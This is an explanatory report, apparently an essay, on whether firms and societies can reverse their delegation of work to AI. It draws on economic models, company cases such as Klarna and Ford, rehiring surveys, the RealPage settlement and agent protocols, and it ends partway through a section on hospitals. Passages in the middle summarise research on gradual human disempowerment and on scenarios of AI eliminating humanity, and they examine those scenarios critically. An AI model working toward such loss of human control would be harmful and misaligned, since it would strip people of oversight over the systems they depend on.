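# Firm-level and society-wide reversibility of delegation to AI

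## What reversibility means for one firm and for a whole society

Delegation to AI means giving an AI system a task or decision that people used to handle. Reversal, or return, means having people do that work again at an acceptable standard. Switching from one AI vendor to another does not count as reversal. Reversal may be easy for a single organization but very hard across an economy of such organizations, because what each one gains by going back depends on its competitors, suppliers and regulators.

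A freight broker finds lorries for companies with goods to move, and its dispatchers traditionally did this by telephone and email. Suppose a broker handed the work to an AI system two years ago but stayed in touch with the dispatchers it let go. It could rehire them within a month. Meanwhile, its largest customers have installed purchasing systems that announce a load and accept bids from other companies' software for only a few seconds, which is too short for a dispatcher to read the details and type a price. This bidding window is an AI-run standard, meaning a format, speed, price or rule that organizations must meet to deal with one another and that in practice takes AI to meet. The broker could still go back to dispatchers, but it would lose most of its business.

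### From each firm to all firms

The central claim is that firms may be unable to undo their delegation to AI together, even if each firm's switching cost is low. The firm-level switching cost, k, is what one organization pays to reverse its own delegation while everyone else carries on as before. It covers the change itself, such as recruitment, retraining and new procedures, but not business the firm loses afterwards, which is counted separately.

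Because k is the cost of one broker's return "while everyone else carries on as before", adding up k for a thousand brokers does not give the cost of all of them returning together. Each figure assumes that the other 999 brokers still use AI. If all thousand wanted dispatchers in the same month, wages would jump and many desks would stay empty. But customers who saw the whole trade going back might reopen their telephone lines, and then each broker would lose less business than if it had returned alone.

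Logicians call the faulty step the fallacy of composition. Palomar College's *Distributive Fallacy*, a teaching page on logic, describes it as a move from a claim about each member of a class to a claim about the class as a whole. Such a move is sometimes sound. Fallacy Files, a reference site on bad arguments, uses the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "expansive" for properties that pass from all the parts to the whole. Visibility is expansive because an object with only visible parts is itself visible, but invisibility is not, because visible objects are made of atoms too small to see.

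If each firm can stop delegating a task to AI, then all firms can, provided that one firm's stopping does not affect another's. For example, a company can stop using AI to summarize its internal meetings whatever other companies do. For work that firms do with or against each other, whether all of them could stop needs a separate argument, even if the answer for a single firm is no. A lone freight broker would lose most of its loads if it stopped using AI, but this does not prove that the whole trade could not stop.

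*Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014), a conference paper on the fallacy of composition, notes that scholars of logic have done little work on it. The paper cites a 1973 textbook by Howard Kahane, who thought that non-trivial examples were unusual in real life. Economics has a well-known example, in a passage on the stock exchange.

### Keynes on liquidity

An investment is liquid when the investor can turn it back into money quickly. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes observed that when owners ran their own firms, a decision to invest was largely irrevocable for both the owner and the community. Organized stock markets changed this only for the owner. Shareholders can now reconsider their investments every day, as if a farmer could check his barometer after breakfast, pull his capital out of farming by eleven and think about returning later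 that week. But the factories and railways stay in place, so Keynes concludes in chapter 12 that investment is never liquid "for the community as a whole", and criticizes orthodox finance for forgetting this.

An individual investor can get out only as long as the others are not all trying to do the same. Keynes argues that investors feel safe while they can rely on a shared convention that present valuations will hold unless there is specific news. He compares investing to musical chairs, which the players enjoy even though they know that some of them will have no seat when the music stops.

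The parallel between selling shares and withdrawing from AI is close but imperfect. Shareholders cannot all sell out, because each seller needs a buyer to take over the commitment. A broker that rehires its dispatchers ends its delegation without passing it to anyone else. All firms could therefore return from AI unless a practical obstacle prevented it, such as a shortage of trained people or a standard that no one can change alone. Keynes's remark is a good warning against assuming that everyone can do what one firm can, but it is weak evidence that any particular economy cannot reverse its delegation.

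### Can, want and together

The word "irreversible" blurs three questions, and quite different evidence answers each of them.

Whether a firm *can* return depends on whether it still has, or can hire, people who know the work, and on whether written procedures exist. The broker with a list of former dispatchers can return in a month. A firm whose experts have retired and whose records describe only the automated process may be unable to return within any useful time, even with plenty of money.

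Whether a firm *wants* to return depends on what it would earn afterwards. Many firms will stay with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and it would be odd to call them trapped. The broker, by contrast, stays because its customers' systems accept nothing else. One way to tell these situations apart is to ask whether the firm would still choose AI if its customers took bids from people again. If it would, the standard is not what keeps it using AI.

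System-level reversal capacity is the ability of organizations to return together, within a stated time and in large enough numbers for the return to last. Unlike the return of a firm acting alone, it depends on what organizations expect each other to do. Keynes describes a newspaper competition in which readers choose the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible competitor ignores his own taste and guesses what the others will guess. A broker weighing a return is in a similar position. It may prefer dispatchers and believe that most other brokers do too, but still stay with AI because it expects the others to stay.

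Some firms have already taken work back from AI, which is good evidence that a firm can do so and may want to. Their experience is weak evidence about a whole society doing so together, because most of their competitors and customers kept delegating to AI.

### Equilibrium, network effect and externality

Economists use three ideas to explain how a group can end up where few of its members would choose to be.

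An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their behavior alone. Where everyone drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left, even if everyone driving on the left would have worked just as well. A network effect occurs when a method becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone does when more of one's friends own one. An externality is a cost or benefit to others that someone doesn't take into account when making a choice. A broker that stops training junior dispatchers saves their wages, but some years later its rivals find fewer experienced dispatchers to hire.

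*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) combines a network effect with an externality in one short formula. It adapts the work of the economist W. Brian Arthur on how markets lock in to one technology, and gives the payoff to a person who delegates, when $n_A$ people do so, as

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

Here $P_A$ is the success rate of delegated work, $C_A$ is its cost, and $r$ is the extra benefit each further adopter brings to the others. The last term is the network effect. The paper also assumes that $P_A$ falls as $n_A$ rises, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to judge results. This fall is the externality because each new adopter makes the work slightly worse for everyone but bears only a small part of the loss.

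One more adopter raises the payoff by $r$ and lowers it by the drop in $P_A$ divided by $C_A$. As long as $r$ is larger, delegation becomes more attractive as it spreads, even while the work gets worse. The paper concludes that individually rational adoption can persist while collective outcomes decline. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that success falls with adoption. If AI systems improve faster than human checking decays, success could rise instead, and the decline would not occur.

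The paper describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by taking the selfish option whatever the others do. For reversal, this claim is stronger than the formula requires. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a joint return to the old method would not last, because every firm would gain by delegating again. With a large network effect, however, firms that had all gone back might have no reason to delegate again, and the difficulty would be getting them all to go back together. Which case holds depends on the size of $r$ and on how well the old method pays, and the formula does not specify either.

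### The gradual disempowerment argument

In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, applied similar reasoning to human influence in general. Their position-paper version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, is titled *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Their scenario begins with AI systems becoming good substitutes for human labour and judgement in companies, governments and cultural life, and no machine suddenly seizes power. Competition then pushes decision-makers to reduce human involvement, and those who resist lose out to those who do not, until the resisters have little influence.

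Kulveit and co-authors argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and voters, and that this incentive weakens if the need disappears. For example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure that its citizens have representation. The same state may also gain unprecedented influence over culture through AI, which could make it harder for people to coordinate and so to resist. They conclude that humanity could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence over the systems it depends on, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

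They mostly explain how firms and societies come to delegate to AI. They give mechanisms and examples for the pressure to delegate, the displacement of those who hold back, and the weakening of institutions' need for people. The displacement step, however, assumes that those who delegate outcompete those who don't in most markets that matter. Customers who pay for human work, or regulators who require it, would slow or stop displacement in some sectors.

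Kulveit and co-authors write less about how a society could reverse its delegation to AI than about how that delegation happens. They give reasons to expect reversal to be difficult, since people would have lost the means to demand change and would find it harder to act together. But they assume that these difficulties would make the loss of human influence permanent, and they use that assumption as a premise when they discuss human extinction as a possible result. They do not estimate how many institutions would have to reverse course at once, what that would cost or how long it would take. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, which may well be true, but the lack of a plan today does not show that one is impossible.

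*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) makes the assumption explicit. It concerns a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical kind of AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The paper proposes a "reversibility threshold", up to which institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise. Beyond it, rebuilding would take so much investment over so long that no institution could rationally choose it over the AGI systems already available. The threshold's location depends on how fast AGI capabilities grow, how deeply institutions have delegated, and how the loss of human capacity is spread among them. Where it lies for major systems is left as an open research question.

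This definition treats two of the earlier questions as one. An institution that finds rebuilding too expensive compared with using a cheaper machine could still rebuild, but doesn't want to at current prices. A subsidy, a legal requirement or a serious failure of the AGI system would change that decision, but none of them would quickly bring back expertise that no living person has.

### What permanence would require

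*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The paper is a failure-mode analysis, which lists the steps that could lead to a bad outcome and examines what might block each one. It defines permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and, permanently, any realistic means of restoring that influence. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation, and a limited interruption of control do not meet this definition.

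Sienicki and Sienicki use separate symbols for the two conditions. $H_{\text{agency}}(t)$ runs from 0 to 1 and describes how much effective influence people have at time $t$. $Q_{\text{agency}}$ is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given that a specified hazardous process is under way. A society could score low on $H_{\text{agency}}$ during a decade of heavy delegation and still have a high $Q_{\text{agency}}$ because it had kept working ways to reverse that delegation. Neither quantity has a measured value, and Sienicki and Sienicki present the scale for $H_{\text{agency}}$ as conceptual shorthand. The separation is still useful because a survey of how much work AI does in an economy provides evidence about $H_{\text{agency}}$ but almost none about $Q_{\text{agency}}$.

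The same paper holds that if a society has failed to recover by some date, an analyst should report only that, because the failure does not prove that recovery is impossible. A claim of permanence must explain why recovery would remain impossible. Under this rule, the gradual disempowerment argument describes a serious possibility, but its last step still needs support. The rule also fits the definition of system-level reversal capacity, which includes a stated time. A sector that could return in ten years but not in ten weeks has some capacity, though perhaps too little for the emergency that prompted the return.

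Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish delegation that is reversible in practice from a nominal right to withdraw it. An organization may keep its legal authority over a system, and the technical ability to switch it off, but still face strong practical pressure to leave it running because it has no workable replacement. Independent fallback systems, experienced staff and rehearsed procedures make interruption less disruptive. For a whole society, these have to be available under the same conditions that made people want to reverse the delegation, and someone has to be able to mobilize them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society can keep its equipment, knowledge and experts yet lose the ability to bring them to where they are needed. They also warn that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same source. For example, if forty brokers each name the same staffing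 agency as their backup and all return to human dispatchers at once, they would have to share that agency's dispatchers.

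## What it takes for a single firm to stop delegating to AI

The firm-level switching cost, k, covers only the one-time expense of going back from AI to human workers. It excludes running costs, such as a freight broker's spending on dispatchers' wages or the AI vendor's monthly fee, which are compared separately.

### What goes into k

Economists call a cost sunk when a firm cannot get the money back by reversing its decision. *Hysteresis losses in economics* gives examples from firms that enter and leave markets. They pay for market research, service networks, advertising and new workers when they enter, and may owe severance pay when they leave. A broker that stops delegating to AI pays both entry and exit costs, because it leaves one way of working and enters another. The table uses invented amounts, in units of $10,000.

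| What the broker pays for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Finding, rehiring and training dispatchers | 4 |
| Rebuilding procedures for work done by people | 2 |
| Ending the AI contract early | 1 |
| Moving records out of the AI system | 1 |
| Work lost during the changeover | 2 |
| **k** | **10** |

Hiring is the largest item here, and it is hard to predict because former employees may set terms. SHL, a British company that sells employment tests, commissioned a survey of workers in June and July 2026. According to People Matters' *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI*, only 6.6% of the US workers said they would not return to a former employer under any circumstances, but nearly half would want a significant pay rise and 43% would want written guarantees of job security. A pay rise raises the monthly cost of staff but doesn't change k. A guarantee may cost nothing when the firm rehires, but it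 makes delegating the work again later harder, and a broker unsure about the future would count that as a reason not to go back to human staff.

Procedures can be harder to restore than a firm expects. In AP's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, a news agency report from October 2026, the analyst Betsy Summers says companies often overlook what employees do beyond their job descriptions, such as sensing moods and holding impromptu meetings. For example, if a broker's dispatchers knew how to calm an angry driver but never wrote down how, the broker can't restore that skill from a manual.

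The other items depend heavily on timing. The broker avoids an early termination fee if it waits for the contract to expire, and moving records costs little if it kept its own copies. Reducing one item can also increase another. If the broker keeps the AI system running for a month while new dispatchers learn the job, it loses less work but pays both wages and AI fees for that month.

### How long the disadvantage must last

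Suppose the AI system has become worse than staff by 2 a month, after counting wages, fees and the quality of the work. If this lasts for $T$ months, returning gains the broker

$$2T - 10$$

The broker breaks even at five months, so it returns only if it expects the disadvantage to last longer. A broker that expects its vendor to fix the problem in three months would be spending 10 to save 6. Another broker with the same k and the same faulty system would return if it trusted the vendor less and expected the fix to take more than five months.

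The calculation excludes what the broker originally spent on adopting AI, because that money is gone whichever way it decides. Managers therefore make a mistake if they keep a poor system to justify the purchase, but not if they keep it because going back would cost more than it saves.

### Why a firm may wait even when returning would pay

The broker can usually decide again next month, when it will know more, but the five-month rule assumes the choice is now or never.

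Suppose the vendor will release an update in two months. The broker thinks the update is equally likely to bring the AI level with staff or to leave the disadvantage in place for another twelve months. The disadvantage will then last either two months or fourteen. The average is eight months, which passes the five-month test. Compared with never returning, going back now saves 16 on average and costs 10, a gain of 6. If the broker waits for the update, half the time the problem goes away and the broker spends nothing. Otherwise, the broker pays 10 to avoid the remaining twelve months of disadvantage, which would cost 24. Waiting therefore gains 7 on average, which makes it the better choice.

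*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, by the economist Avinash Dixit (1989), is the standard treatment of this problem. It studies a firm deciding whether to enter or leave a market when the price of its product follows a random walk, meaning that past changes don't help predict the next one. The paper treats an idle firm and an active firm as call options on each other. A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. The idle firm can become active by paying the entry cost, and the active firm can become idle by paying the exit cost. Acting now gives up the chance to decide with better information, so the firm waits until conditions are clearly better than break-even.

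The same reasoning carries over to delegation. Let $A$ be the AI system's monthly advantage over staff, which is negative when staff do better. Let $I$ be the one-off cost of adopting AI and $\rho$ the monthly interest rate. A firm certain that today's $A$ would last forever would adopt AI once $A$ rose above $\rho I$ and return once it fell below $-\rho k$. Under uncertainty, Dixit's result moves both triggers outward:

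$$A_{\text{adopt}} > \rho I, \qquad A_{\text{return}} < -\rho k$$

If k is 10 and interest is 1% a month, a broker certain about the future would stop delegating once delegating made it permanently worse off by just over 0.1 a month. An uncertain broker would tolerate a larger disadvantage before stopping, perhaps a much larger one.

Between the two triggers, a firm keeps doing whatever it already does. Suppose two brokers have identical costs and customers, but one adopted AI two years ago, when it had a large advantage over dispatchers that has since shrunk to nothing. Neither broker now has a reason to switch, because the one with dispatchers would gain nothing by buying AI and the other would have to pay k to remove it. This is hysteresis, which means that the present state depends on past conditions, so restoring the old conditions need not restore the old state.

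Dixit found significant hysteresis even with small sunk costs. A firm with a low k may therefore keep a mediocre AI system for some time, even without pressure from trading partners. If firms are slow to stop delegating, hysteresis within each firm is a simpler explanation than industry-wide lock-in and would need to be ruled out first.

How long firms wait depends on what kind of uncertainty they face. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the analysis to a broad class of assumptions about how conditions change. The gap between the triggers tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but greater volatility has no single effect on it. More persistent shocks make well-established firms more likely to leave, which makes sense because a lasting disadvantage gives them more time to recover k. For AI, much depends on whether managers expect a fault to persist after the next model release. If they expect rapid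 improvement, they have good reason to keep delegating through a bad year.

Under the theory, firms should also wait before adopting, but many don't. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64% of whom said the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Firms that adopt this early should want to go back more often than Dixit's cautious firm would.

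### A firm that could return for free

Sunk costs are one reason for a firm to keep delegating to AI. In a model by Banerjee and Singh with no sunk costs, the firm still does not stop delegating, but for a different reason.

Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, set out the Human-AI Task Allocation model, in which an organization gives each task to whoever does it at the lowest risk-adjusted cost. AI replaces a person when

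$$C' + \lambda R' < C + \lambda R$$

$C$ is the cost of the person and $R$ is the risk of employing them, such as errors, absence or resignation. $C'$ and $R'$ are the cost and risk of the AI system, where the risk combines unreliability, legal exposure and damage to reputation. The weight $\lambda$ reflects how heavily the organization weighs risk. Because costs are linear and each worker or system can take on unlimited work, the cheapest option gets the whole task, and a small change in cost can move all the work at once.

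Their Corollary 5, which they call the irreversibility of automation, assumes that switching costs are negligible, that human costs and organizational constraints stay fixed, and that the risk-adjusted cost of AI never rises. Write $\tilde{C}$ for the person's risk-adjusted cost and $\tilde{C}'(t)$ for the AI system's at time $t$. If AI is cheaper at some time $t_0$, then at every later time

$$\tilde{C}'(t) \le \tilde{C}'(t_0) < \tilde{C}$$

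and the organization never gives the work back to that person. The proof is hardly longer than the statement, because the assumptions do nearly all the work. If one option is cheaper today and its rival can never catch up, a firm that minimizes cost has no occasion to change its mind.

The word "irreversibility" is misleading here because, with k close to zero, the firm could bring people back at any time but chooses not to. A new firm would make the same choice as one that had used AI for years, so Banerjee and Singh's description of the result as path dependence is also misleading. In Dixit's model, by contrast, two firms facing the same conditions can behave differently because of their pasts.

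A worked example by Banerjee and Singh suggests how much conditions would have to change before a firm had a financial reason to stop delegating to AI. An analyst at a professional services firm with 341 employees has a risk-adjusted cost of $101,500 a year, compared with about $41,000 for the AI system, of which $30,000 is a charge for risk. With nothing else changing, the system's underlying risk figure would have to triple for the analyst to become cheaper. In a variant with much heavier legal exposure, the AI system still costs only about $65,000. These risk figures are assumptions, and a firm that had just lost a major client because of an AI error might choose very different ones.

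Several changes would undo the result:

- Staff become cheaper or better, for example through lower wages, training or a redesign of the job.
- The AI vendor raises its prices, which breaks the assumption that AI never becomes more expensive.
- Errors, lawsuits or lost customers show that the AI system carries more risk than the firm had thought.
- A new rule requires people to do some of the work.

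Banerjee and Singh show that if AI remains strictly cheaper, a rule requiring a minimum share of human work would lead the firm to give people exactly that share. They also list switching costs among the changes that could lead the firm back to human work. That is hard to follow, since switching costs would give a firm already using the cheaper option even less reason to leave it.

The model covers a single organization, so it leaves out the labor market. Banerjee and Singh acknowledge that widespread adoption could lower some wages as displaced workers look for jobs and raise others as demand for skills shifts. Assuming fixed human costs is therefore reasonable for one small broker but much less so for a whole industry.

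### Companies that took work back

Press reports of companies going back to people cover several different kinds of events. Ivanova reports that McDonald's used AI to take drive-through orders for three years, then ended the effort after mistakes that included an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. That was an abandoned trial, and trials are usually easy to end because the company hasn't yet dismantled its old way of working. The IBM survey found that only 16% of AI projects had spread across the whole enterprise, so many failed projects leave little to reverse. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* refers to many companies scrapping plans for automated customer support, but a scrapped plan may never have moved any work to AI. A company that replaces one chatbot with another has changed vendors but still delegates the work to AI.

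Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of an apparent return to human workers. In 2024 it said its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and in December of that year it said it had hired nobody for a year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had produced "lower quality", and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. By then the new customer-service scheme had two freelance agents. Ivanova reports that, apart from hiring these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and that a spokesperson called the company "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski said the hiring was not a reversal on AI, according to Mousicos (2025) in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*.

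Klarna had never stopped using people for customer service either. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company still had "the few thousand human agents" through outsourcing, and hoped that the freelancers would eventually replace these outsourced agents. The tech writer Gergely Orosz, who tested the chatbot in 2024, found that it recited documentation and quickly passed him to human support. Klarna restored a promise of human contact and did some recruiting, but people had been providing the service all along.

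Commonwealth Bank of Australia changed course much faster. In late July 2025 it said it no longer needed 45 customer-service roles after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025) reports that the bank expected the bot to cut calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased. The staff union told Information Age, a technology news site, that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. On August 21 the bank apologized and said its assessment had been wrong. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take redundancy.

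The bank cancelled these 45 job cuts after what Crozier (2025), in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, describes as a three-week review, so it still had the employees and hardly needed to recruit or retrain anyone. The reversal was also small. The 45 roles made up under 2% of the bank's roughly 2,400 contact-centre staff and half of the 90 total job cuts counted by the Cootamundra Herald, a regional newspaper. Commonwealth Bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) describes how the bank was still developing and deploying AI at the end of that year.

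Ford's case involves more people and deeper expertise. In June 2026 the carmaker said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Illingworth (2026), in *The Work AI Handed Back*, writes that Ford had let go of the engineers who used to do this work and then put 350 back on it. But IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that the hiring and promotions took place over three years, that some of the engineers came from suppliers, and that Ford has not said it dismissed all 350 because of AI. Ford also credits AI, together with its engineers, for recent gains in quality. Ford seems to have restored human judgement to a process that had relied too much on automation, over a far longer period than the bank's three weeks.

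IBM is a doubtful example of a firm that stopped delegating to AI. Information Age lists it among companies that rehired after replacing much of a human resources department with AI. But Illingworth reports that IBM's HR system answers 94% of queries while the company triples its graduate hiring. If so, AI still does most of that HR work, and the new graduates may be doing something else.

### Surveys of rehiring

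Two widely quoted surveys on rehiring after AI-related job cuts both report a figure of 32%, but the figures don't confirm each other because they are shares of different groups. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 US hiring managers. Of all 2,000, 32% said their organization had cut a role mainly because of AI or automation and later rehired for exactly that role, according to IBTimes UK. The workforce-planning company Orgvue reported in March 2026 that 32% of organizations that had dismissed workers because of AI later had to rehire, according to People Matters. If half of Robert Half's managers worked at organizations that had made such cuts, the comparable rate in its survey would be 64%.

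Neither figure measures the share of delegated work that returned to people. A manager could answer yes because of a single role in a company of thousands. Among Robert Half's managers whose organizations had rehired, 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge or context, and 38% said the need for human oversight or quality control was greater than expected. When a firm rehires someone to check an AI system's output, the system still does the delegated work.

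A bigger problem with the SHL survey is that its result is hard to believe as reported. According to People Matters, nearly one in five US workers surveyed had lost their job to AI and then been invited back. Applied to the whole American workforce, that would be tens of millions of people, whereas AP puts the number affected by AI-era job cuts in the tens of thousands. The People Matters headline gives the figure as a share of workers laid off because of AI, which would be far more believable.

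All three companies sell services to employers that are hiring or reorganizing, so they have an interest in the subject. Reversals may also be undercounted. SHL's Lucy Beaumont told AP that companies don't always publicize them, since shareholders may have welcomed the original cuts. AP itself concludes that it is hard to know how common they are.

The company cases are better evidence that a firm can return to human workers than that doing so is cheap. Klarna had thousands of outsourced agents, the bank's employees had not yet left, and Ford could recruit from its suppliers. Customers of Klarna and the bank could still deal with a person by phone or message. None of these companies had to find workers after a whole generation had stopped learning the job. The cases also leave out any company that judged a return too expensive and kept its AI system, because a decision to change nothing rarely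 makes the news.

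## How competitors, suppliers and regulators make leaving costlier

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford could give work back to people without outside approval, because their customers did not need a machine to do it. Where other organizations have adapted to AI, how much business a firm loses after paying k depends on its competitors, trading partners and the rules it works under.

### When a standard really takes AI

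Ordinary software can meet some requirements that seem to require AI. A machine-readable standard, for example, sets a fixed format so that a program can process each message without a person interpreting it. Suppose one of the freight broker's customers accepts bids only as a data file with fields for the load, the price and the pickup time. A dispatcher can type these into a form, and ordinary software will produce the file. The broker pays once for the form, which adds a little to k, and its dispatchers continue to set prices.

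A bidding window of a few seconds makes it harder for a freight broker to stop using AI. The broker might still manage on routine loads, because dispatchers could write a price list each morning and ordinary software could apply it all day. It would struggle with loads that need judgment, such as fragile cargo crossing a mountain pass in winter. A standard prevents a return to human work only if people using ordinary software can't meet its deadline, volume or price.

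### Competitors: prices and response times

When most firms in a market let AI set prices or answer requests, customers get used to the results. A firm that gives these tasks back to people may then lose customers who won't wait for a quote, and may lose income because it adjusts prices too slowly.

Rental housing in the US is a well-documented case of competitors sharing a pricing system. RealPage is the country's largest supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the US Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a court filing that explains the department's antitrust settlement with RealPage, two of the company's products used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend a rent for each type of apartment. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Rules called guardrails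 could override the model. According to the department's complaint, a recommendation could rise above a ceiling based on competitors' data but could not fall below a floor based on the same data.

A landlord who gave up RealPage's software and went back to a human pricing manager would have lost the information about rivals' leases that the software gave its users. That information became more useful as more landlords supplied data, a network effect. The US Justice Department alleged that other software makers could not compete with RealPage unless they made similar data agreements with landlords.

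The same allegations give a reason to doubt that leaving was costly. If the software held rents above the competitive level, a landlord who left could charge slightly less than the neighbors, fill the building and still do well. Landlords also appear to have priced many apartments without it. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports an allegation by North Carolina's attorney general that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

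The Justice Department announced its proposed settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge had approved it by May 19, 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The main terms change how RealPage's software works for every landlord who uses it.

| Part of the software | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|
| Data for pricing an apartment | The owner's own data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
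| Confidential data for training the models | At least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Geographic detail in the models | No finer than a state, and for future models no finer than the whole country |
| Limits on price changes | The same percentage up and down, with each landlord choosing the percentage |
| Recommended rents | Landlords may reject them, and RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting them |
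| Automatic acceptance | Each landlord sets the conditions individually |

A monitor will check compliance for three years, which could be extended by 18 months. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four. Newsday reported that RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing under the federal deal. Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. A court approved the settlements of those lawsuits in October 2026, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*.

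The settlement lets landlords keep delegating rent-setting to software, but they now give up less by leaving, because those who stay no longer benefit from data on their rivals' current leases. The department changed this for all users at once by settling with a single supplier. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, went further and agreed with several states not to use RealPage to set rents, although it could still use other software without breaking that promise.

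The department could use antitrust law because competitors were pooling confidential information. That law would be much less useful against a standard that arose after many firms had separately bought fast AI systems.

Response times could become a standard of that kind. American health insurers often must approve a treatment before they will pay for it, a step called prior authorization. Becker's Payer Issues' *How payers are 'embracing AI's benefits'* reports an industry target of giving at least 80% of approvals for electronic requests in real time by 2027. Once employers and patients expect that speed, an insurer whose nurses take two days will look slow.

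Even so, insurers may not need AI to meet the 80% target. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), an issue brief from a health policy research group, notes that insurers have long used decision trees, which are fixed sequences of questions, to approve requests. An insurer could give up AI, keep decision trees for simple requests and leave the rest to nurses. Whether it met the target would depend on how many requests were simple.

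### Suppliers and customers: exchanges between software agents

If buyers and sellers both use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, they can move orders and payments to exchanges where the agents deal directly with each other. A supplier that returned to human staff alone would then lose any customer that no longer ordered any other way. The likelihood of this depends partly on the protocols, the agreed rules for messages between programs.

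The most widely used agent protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 to connect AI systems with tools and data. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (2026) reports tens of thousands of MCP servers (small programs that offer tools to agents) and hundreds of thousands of tools. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) mentions only "over 1,000 community integrations", presumably because it counts something narrower.

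Agents that bargain with each other also need a shared way to communicate. IBM released its Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025, and Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) a month later. A2A reached version 1.0 on April 9, 2026, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) handles payments, and *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) describes it as a possible extension of both A2A and MCP. AP2 produces signed records of what the user wanted, what was in the cart and the payment itself. According to *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026), these three records form a chain of evidence from the user's instruction to the final settlement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also started an initiative on agent standards.

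These facts show that agents have the technical means to trade with each other, but not how much they do so. A company can publish an MCP server even if no customer requires anyone to use it. The *Baseline Assessment* cites an adoption roadmap that begins with access to tools and ends with decentralized marketplaces of agents, which suggests that trade between strangers' agents is among the least developed uses.

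The message formats allow a person to answer A2A requests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists JSON-RPC, HTTP with JSON, and gRPC as the formats A2A messages can take. Ordinary programs used all three for years before A2A existed. A developer could therefore build a screen that shows a dispatcher an incoming A2A request and sends back whatever price the dispatcher types.

This works if the customer's agent waits ten minutes for an answer, but not if agents exchange many messages a second, as some engineers propose for managing mobile phone networks. You can't tell which case applies to a supplier just because its contract names A2A, so a firm planning a return should check the response deadline.

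Uncertainty about agents' legal authority may slow the move to agent-only trade. A2A relies on existing security methods to identify and authorize agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the parties need further arrangements to establish legal authority between them. A customer unsure whether an agent's promise binds the supplier has a reason to keep a person involved in large contracts.

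Online platforms can also refuse agents altogether. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models who should decide whether a customer may let an agent operate an account. If the platform decides, it can block agents after customers and software makers have invested in them, so both invest too little. If the customer decides, some of the security and privacy risks fall on other people. In many cases, Zhang and Xu favor certification that protects agents that meet safety requirements and lets platforms refuse the rest.

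By one definition, an agent may do only what the account holder could already do by hand, so a broker could stop using an agent and log in directly the next morning. This protection lasts only while the platform keeps a version of the service that people can operate. A platform that removed its manual interface to save money would create an AI-run standard, even if it had first offered agents as an option.

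### Hospitals, insurers and the cost of going back alone

US hospitals and health insurers deal with each other over millions of claims, and both now use AI. Insurers use it to check whether treatments are necessary and bills are correct. Hospitals use it to write up consultations, assign billing codes, prepare authorization requests and draft appeals when an insurer refuses to pay.

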